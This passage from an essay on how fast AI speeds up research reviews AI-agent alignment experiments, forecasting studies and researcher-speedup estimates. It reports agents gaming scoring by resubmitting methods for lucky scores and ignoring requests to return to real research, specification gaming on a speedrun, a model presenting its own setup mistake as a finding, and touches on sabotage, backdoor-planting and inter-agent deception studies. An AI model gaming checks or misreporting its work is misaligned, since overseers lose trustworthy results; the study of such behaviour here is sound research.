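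The panelists' reasons are more relevant to the ten-field model. Those who gave low chances often argued that the prize problems needed deep new concepts that AI of that kind could not supply. Those who gave high chances often pointed out that mathematics can be checked. The outcome was closer to the second group's forecasts, which supports giving ease of checking more weight than insight, as the January model does. But this is only one case, and a lack of insight could still delay progress for a long time in a field without proofs.

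*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054.

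Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics much more than in the other fields, so they can get the order of fields wrong as well as the dates. If they had underestimated every field equally, their ranking could still have been right.

### Scores made partly by AI models

AI models supplied three eighths of each score in the January forecast. That doesn't invalidate the forecast, since AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute also uses a group of AI models to produce the weekly probabilities of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

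But AI forecasters built that record on questions with known answers. Nobody will ever learn whether alignment theory deserved 1.38 for ease of checking, so neither the author nor the models can have a track record at such scoring. Alexander considers it an open problem how much AI's accuracy falls on less traditional questions. The four sets of scores also aren't independent, because the chatbots were trained on overlapping text, probably including essays that describe alignment theory as hard to check, and the author read AI-written reports before scoring. Their agreement may only reflect a common view.

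The method also doesn't convert points into time. A gap of 1.24 points could correspond to a delay of a month or of three years, so a forecaster can't put the totals into a formula for researcher-years. The model is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement, because two people who differ about the order can compare weights and see that they differ about, say, chips.

In a trial interview with a researcher, the author found that asking for a rating of 1 to 10 worked poorly, and that asking how much faster a particular tool would have made last month's work was more useful. The author proposed using such interviews to break each field into its daily tasks, and repeatedly running experiments that measure how much AI speeds up researchers in different fields.

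## Experiments in which AI agents carried out research

Researchers can give AI agents a problem and see how far they get, instead of rating research fields. Anthropic has published two experiments of this kind on safety research, one in April 2026 and one in August. Both used outcome-gradable problems, on which a computer can score success automatically. Agents have done much worse on problems that are vaguer, or where people had already made more progress.

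### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI becomes smarter than people, people will have to train and supervise it without always knowing whether its answers are right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The goal is to find a training method that makes the strong model almost as good as if it had learned from correct labels.

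The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, they had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers call their score "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 75 percent by learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

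Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own isolated workspace, shared its findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which is the rate used earlier to count the workforce by price.

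The human work probably cost about as much as the agents' work. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, or about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. For similar money, the agents worked seven times as many hours and got a far better result. But the people were tuning existing methods to set a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The people's 0.23 came from a week of careful work on published methods, so it doesn't indicate how far people could get on this problem.

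Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly, and scored 0.78. Some ideas worked even though the researchers had expected those lines of research to fail. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking these methods than they would have spent inventing them.

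### How much direction the agents needed

To keep the agents from settling on similar ideas, the researchers gave them different vague hints, such as using tools for studying a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Nine agents without hints scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. A few sentences from a person therefore accounted for much of the difference between 0.7 and 0.97.

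Agents did worse when given more detailed direction. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, while those without one ran small tests first. The researchers also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, but the list leaned heavily toward a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded good didn't work. These comparisons come from small runs during development, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

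In Anthropic's August experiment, by contrast, 30 teams of agents that each started from an experienced human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and teams with more varied ideas didn't score higher. The August agents may have needed less help because they used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and began by reading a shared survey of earlier research.

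The two results leave the crowding penalty for AI researchers uncertain. Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, but a literature survey might be an easy remedy. Both experiments used far too few agents to show what would happen with 100,000.

### Whether the April methods worked elsewhere

To see whether the agents' two best methods worked beyond the original chatbot answers, Anthropic tried them on two new tasks, judging solutions to math problems and judging computer code. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at judging code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

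Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. The company's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78, so the failure isn't direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 which answer it preferred was too simple, and they didn't try others.

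The agents were also good at finding patterns peculiar to one dataset. On math and code, methods that exploited these patterns still passed the usual check for overfitting, which is to test them on harder questions of the same kind. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. For a labor forecast, this means some of what AI researchers appear to produce will not work in practice.

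### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents the more practical job of fixing ten known faults in small open models. Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and got a score. It then read the other agents' findings and tried again.

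The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on all of them to score well. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 43 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 63 percent. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

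| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96 percent |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 percent |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79 percent |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67 percent |
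| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60 percent |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57 percent |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41 percent |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 percent |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 percent |
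| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26 percent |

These methods carried over to new settings better than the April ones. They worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly improved results on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through difficult conversations to provoke bad behavior. Using several benchmarks probably helped, because agents that optimized only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalize. In a further test, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models (32 billion and 72 billion parameters) and reduced all ten faults together.

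The agents mostly refined methods people had already published. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals were versions of one known technique, training the model on its own honest answers. Much of this resembles what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work. The title of a later version of the paper drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### Why the comparison with people is not like for like

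In August, the agents beat 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents made about 150 attempts per fault and learned from each one. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, which the people might have fixed on a second try. The agents' result is also biased upward, because the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually partly luck. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, and notes that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might do better.

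The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent, but the first figure is for the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

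The experiment allows a rough estimate of what an agent-hour is worth. The human researchers spent at most 240 hours on their thirty ideas, at up to eight hours each, or about 34 hours for each of the seven faults. Five agents took 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea, so up to that point an agent-hour was worth at most about one human hour. Running the model cost about $4 per agent-hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. A full 48-hour run with five agents cost up to $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though the $960 leaves out the chips for training.

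The agents kept improving after they outperformed the human ideas, but nobody knows how long people would have needed to match the agents. The same is true of the April experiment, so neither experiment can be used to calculate a speedup.

### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

Developers hope that AI will help align stronger successors, so Anthropic also tested this on a small scale. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to align, one that hadn't been through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

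Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit that covered all ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, compared with roughly 300,000 in one published training recipe for an open model.

This result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 did nine tenths of the alignment team's job in 60 hours. Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing the score that the researchers used to judge it, while the released model's training had many other aims. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so the test is a poor guide to much larger gaps in ability.

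As with the other fixes, it is unclear whether the repairs would survive further training. The experiment is still good evidence that once people have built an audit they trust, AI can find within days training data that lets a model pass it.

### Agents that tried to game the scoring

In both experiments, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. The April researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

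In August, the researchers used another copy of Opus 4.8 to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Anthropic reported came from a cheating attempt. The agents were easier to catch because they often wrote down what they were doing as they reasoned, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do this.

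Preventing cheating can take a lot of work even when agents rarely cheat. People had to hide the test data, write the rules and build the monitors before the agents could do anything useful, and the cost per agent-hour doesn't include that work.

### Epoch AI's harder tests

Having an automatic score doesn't guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new way to train language models after the models' initial training. The agents had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time.

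GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training also fell short, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea rather than having one.

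For a typical fault, Anthropic's August agents trained about 150 methods using about 75 hours of GPU time, a fortieth of what each Epoch agent had. The most likely reason they did so much better is that they started from small models that nobody had tried to fix, so standard techniques helped a lot. Epoch's agents started from a strong existing method and had to find something new. An automatic score lets researchers check progress, but progress can still be hard when others have already found the easy improvements.

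Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which has no automatic score. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart write that the test had 11 tasks in five areas, including designing research projects and writing short research reports. Each model got about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

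The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models rather than a mistake in its own setup. A person had to notice the mistake, whereas on a problem with an automatic score, an agent would probably see a bad score and look for the cause.

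Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

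The models in Epoch's staff test, like the human researchers in Anthropic's August experiment, had one attempt and no scores to learn from. Part of the gap between Anthropic's results and Epoch's may come from this difference in feedback rather than from ability. But real research often provides no scores, so forecasters shouldn't adjust for the difference in feedback on problems that nobody can grade.

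The best model's score rose from 65 to 82 percent in about a month, which suggests that the gap could close soon if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. But at 82 percent, a person still has to find and fix the remaining faults. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch has since partly automated that work.

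### What other groups have found

No outside group appears to have published a replication of either Anthropic experiment, although Anthropic released the code for both. The closest test is by Arcadia Impact, which has its own alignment team. The forum post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three Arcadia projects, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results.

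In the first project, agents taught a model artificial combinations of concepts, and their scores rose steadily. A closer look at the logs revealed some small-scale cheating that the researcher in charge had missed.

The second project was to plant a hidden behavior in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The agents reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, so they built harder tests of their own and then solved the problem. A second run went similarly. The team considers this by far its most successful project, and suspects the agents did better because they no longer had a score to maximize.

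The third project had no good measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a controversial claim, that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and write a blog post about it. Another AI model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting it. When the researchers asked them to return to real research, they mostly continued to try to raise the score. A second run with a different model did no better.

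The third project is probably the most relevant to conceptual safety research, and its results are discouraging. But the prompt specified which conclusion the agents should argue for, which may have led them to take the task less seriously. The project also covered only one question and used a poor grader. The second project is more encouraging because it suggests that agents can sometimes build their own measures for a technical problem.

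Another forum post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ("sota" means state of the art), describes agents trying to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable set the record but also gamed the rules. The problem is well defined and people had already put some effort into it, so it is a better test than a problem no one had worked on.

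The UK's AI Security Institute has studied whether models deliberately sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. This is some reason not to discount today's AI labor heavily for sabotage, but it doesn't show how good the research is. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a simplified copy of Anthropic's April setup, with two agents and stored scores. It studies how agents persuade and deceive each other, so it isn't a replication of Anthropic's experiment.

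### From gradable problems to the whole field

Even if AI could solve every problem in safety research that a computer can score, it would replace only that part of each researcher's job. A forecaster who counted each agent as one or more researchers, and concluded that a field of 1,000 people had become a field of 100,000, would therefore overstate the growth in research labor.

Say the field spends a fifth of its time on gradable problems, and research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI takes over the gradable fifth, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.25x, however many agents join. That is the same as hiring 250 more people able to do every part of the job. In general:

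general researcher-equivalents gained = size of the field × g ÷ (1 − g)

Here g is the share of the field's time spent on gradable problems. The last column below assumes that people still spend a fifth of the original time on each gradable problem, choosing it, building the scoring and checking the results.

| Share of time on gradable problems | Speedup of the field | Researchers gained by a field of 1,000 | Researchers gained if people still do a fifth of the gradable work |
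|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1x | 111 | 87 |
| 20 percent | 1.25x | 250 | 190 |
| 50 percent | 2x | 1,000 | 667 |
| 80 percent | 5x | 4,000 | 1,778 |
| 95 percent | 20x | 19,000 | 3,167 |

Nobody has measured the share in the first column. Anthropic's experiments are evidence that AI can already do much of the work on some gradable problems, but Anthropic did not design them to measure how common such problems are. Anthropic chose the April problem because it was unusually easy to score, and the August faults because good benchmarks for them already existed.

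People can also raise g by inventing good measures that make vague problems gradable, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. They hope that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents on work that is hard to grade. If so, solving the gradable problem of weak-to-strong training would raise g for the whole field. The uneven results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that the April methods are not yet good enough.

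Some problems will be harder for AI agents to research. Anthropic points out that new or very rare failures have no benchmark, and that other failures may appear only when a model works for days on a task. An August team could make about 150 attempts in 48 hours because each training run took half an hour. If each run took two days, five agents working one run at a time would make five attempts in the same 48 hours and lose much of their advantage over people. Anthropic worries that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, which developers can test more quickly.

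The formula's fixed proportions are also too strict, because a lot of gradable work can sometimes replace a little judgment. For example, agents can try 150 methods where a person would use judgment to choose three. Anthropic suggests that the volume of attempts might make up for a lack of "research taste", and the August results fit that idea. More attempts did not help in Arcadia's blog-post project, where the agents could not reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

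All these numbers will go out of date as models improve. The April agents ran on Opus 4.6, and in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6 on one gradable problem. Better models will get more done in each hour, but by the formula above, the field speeds up much more when agents can do a larger share of its work. If a field spends half its time on gradable problems and agents do those problems ten times as fast as people, the field works 1.8 times as fast. Making the agents ten times faster still raises this only to just under 2 times, while having agents do 80 percent of the work at their original speed raises it to 3.6 times.

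## Measurements of how much AI speeds up human researchers

In the experiments above, AI agents worked mostly alone, but in most AI research today, people still choose the problems and hand parts of the work to agents. Several groups have tried to measure how much AI changes how fast these people work. Their estimates range from somewhat slower than without AI to about twelve times as fast, partly because AI improved between the measurements and partly because the groups measured different things.

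### METR's randomized trial

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI tools, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

METR (2026) reports that developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), though they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI.

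The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. But the developers' overestimate of their own speed still matters, because many later figures for AI researchers come from asking people how much faster they are. Taking 19 percent longer means working at 0.84x, so developers who believed they were working at 1.2x overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4.

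### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

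Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight to 9 hours each and two to 1 hour each. AI saves 26 percent of the total time. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10 percent.

Agents also made it hard to record how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do by hand, and one completed none of them.

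A reanalysis can recover only part of what is missing, because it can't include tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup across all the tasks, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. The comparison of people using Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, described in the last section, gave everyone the same task. It measured the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI.

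METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That difference between speed and value comes up in every later estimate.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is of AI agents working alone. METR gives agents tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it took the people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

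The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models, using a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

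A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a researcher for 27 hours. If a researcher gives it ten tasks of that length, it will get about five wrong, and someone has to find out which. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

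The figures for long tasks are also rough. The version of the test that METR released in January 2026 has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

That result led Cotra, who now works at METR, to revise a January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to the January forecast, although METR used harder tasks for that measurement.

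Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. People can't usefully split the work of debugging one error, but most software projects that take months consist of shorter jobs. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size while other agents divided up the work. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

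In safety research, AI is furthest behind people in judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, and scoring arguments is close to what a reviewer of conceptual work does. Two tasks are too few to show how far behind AI is, but they are direct evidence about work that most benchmarks leave out.

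AI also does worse on ordinary work inside companies than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with the 46 percent result because the intern works under human direction.

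*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the task lengths that forecasters infer from the chart were 33 times those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and company staff know their projects while METR's testers don't. Even so, a forecaster who used METR's time horizons to decide when AI could take over a safety team's work would probably choose too early a date.

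### Greenblatt's estimate for April 2026

In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that engineers and researchers could use AI to do many specific tasks with a third to a tenth of the human time, but that the overall engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic was only 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

One reason is that other tasks speed up much less. Suppose an engineer used to spend 18 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI makes 6x faster, and AI doesn't help with the rest. Those 18 hours shrink to 3, so the same work takes 25 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.6x.

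Another is that people change what they do. Say the engineer fills the free 15 hours with more tasks that AI does 6x faster. Those tasks would take 90 hours by hand, so the whole week's work would take 130 hours without AI, which looks like a 3.25x speedup. But the extra tasks weren't worth doing before AI. If each by-hand hour of them is worth a quarter of an ordinary hour, they add 22.5 hours of value, and the week's output is worth about 62 ordinary hours, which is again 1.6x.

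Greenblatt therefore prefers to ask how much faster a person would have to work, at everything, before they would give up AI tools in exchange. Asking how long today's work would take without AI might give an answer of 3x to 20x. The lower figure also accounts for the quality of AI-written code, which tends to be sloppier and less well understood than code people write themselves.

Greenblatt estimates a speedup of between 1.15x and 1.2x for AI progress as a whole, which is lower than his estimate for engineering. It is lower because engineering is only part of research labor, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

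Greenblatt published these estimates as best guesses, without the calculation, but the steps are easy to reproduce. The exponent of 0.55 on labor comes from a separate Greenblatt argument that Kwa cites, and the three-quarters weight on engineering is an assumption:

research labor: 1.6^0.75 ≈ 1.42x

algorithmic progress, with the same chips: 1.42^0.55 ≈ 1.21x

AI progress, if algorithms account for 70 percent: 1 + 0.7 × 0.21 ≈ 1.15x

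If engineering had a weight of only one half, the final figure would be 1.10x, below Greenblatt's range. So Greenblatt must think that engineering makes up most of research labor, or that AI also speeds up some of the other work.

Greenblatt wrote this just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it was soon out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

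### Estimating researchers' speed from their code

Kwa started from a count instead of a guess, the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else:

speedup = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and AI doesn't help with the other half, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. Applying the same rule to the company's earlier figures gives a trend:

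| Quarter | Code merged per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| First of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x |
| Second of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x |

The rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but the speedup stays between 2.75x and 2.91x for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If code were a poor substitute for thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so producing eight times the code would require an enormous gain in coding speed, which would free a lot of time for thinking. If code were a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, so the same eightfold rise would require a much smaller gain in coding speed.

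The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase would be 4.4-fold. Kwa also corrects for AI helping less with the most important code, and the two corrections together give a speedup of about 1.8x to 2.1x. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it for fun. Kwa's central estimate, which counts only AI's help with code, is about 2.5x.

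That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling Anthropic's overall pace of progress. The statement appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. Kwa thinks the two figures measure different things. By Greenblatt's exponent, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, because they still wait for the same chips. To double the pace, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

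Epoch AI analyzed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a similar way. AI models estimated how long an experienced developer would have needed to make each change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days.

### What company surveys add

Anthropic's staff have given much higher figures than these calculations produce. An earlier system card reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, and the median in the March 2026 survey was 4x. Cotra says that by November, staff were informally reporting about 12x.

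METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4, as developers in the 2025 trial did, the true median in March would have been about 2.8x. That matches Kwa's figure for the following quarter, but nobody knows whether today's researchers overestimate by the same factor or a larger one.

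System cards have also begun to estimate the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated AI's speedup at 1.5x or more, and that a later card for a Haiku model estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

### Working backward from the pace of progress

METR worked inside Anthropic to produce its November estimate that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and included interviews with about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models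 from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The steps that turned 1.6x into 1.15x can run in the opposite direction. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7x speedup to AI, and the same assumptions then give:

| | Greenblatt, April | METR's estimate, October |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | 1.15x | 1.7x |
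| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x | 2x |
| Research labor | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| Engineering | 1.6x | 5.4x |

If the true acceleration were 1.4, the figure that includes all developers, and AI caused about four fifths of it, research labor would have sped up only about 2x. The public evidence is therefore consistent with a wide range of speedups, even if the formula is correct.

Cotra gets a higher figure with similar reasoning. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, and if labor and computing power matter equally, that takes a 4x to 9x speedup of labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace takes more labor each month. Cotra suggests the speedup of labor may now be about 10x, which is close to the 12x that staff report. The agreement carries some weight because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence, but both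 are very uncertain.

A 10x speedup of labor here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done per day, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much from hiring, however many people it added, because people on a larger team slow each other down. For a forecast of safety labor, this means 1,000 researchers working at 10x would get more done than 10,000 at normal speed.

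If extra labor has already doubled the pace of progress, limited compute can't be capping it just above the old pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the result rules out the strongest views that compute is a bottleneck, but still thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress later.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might "imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. All of these figures are for research that makes AI more capable.

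### A safety project that outgrew its toy models

There is far less data for safety research, and the most detailed account comes from one researcher. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to split the internal numbers of a neural network into parts that people can understand. The team repeatedly trained many small models with different settings, worked out from the results what had gone wrong, and tried again.

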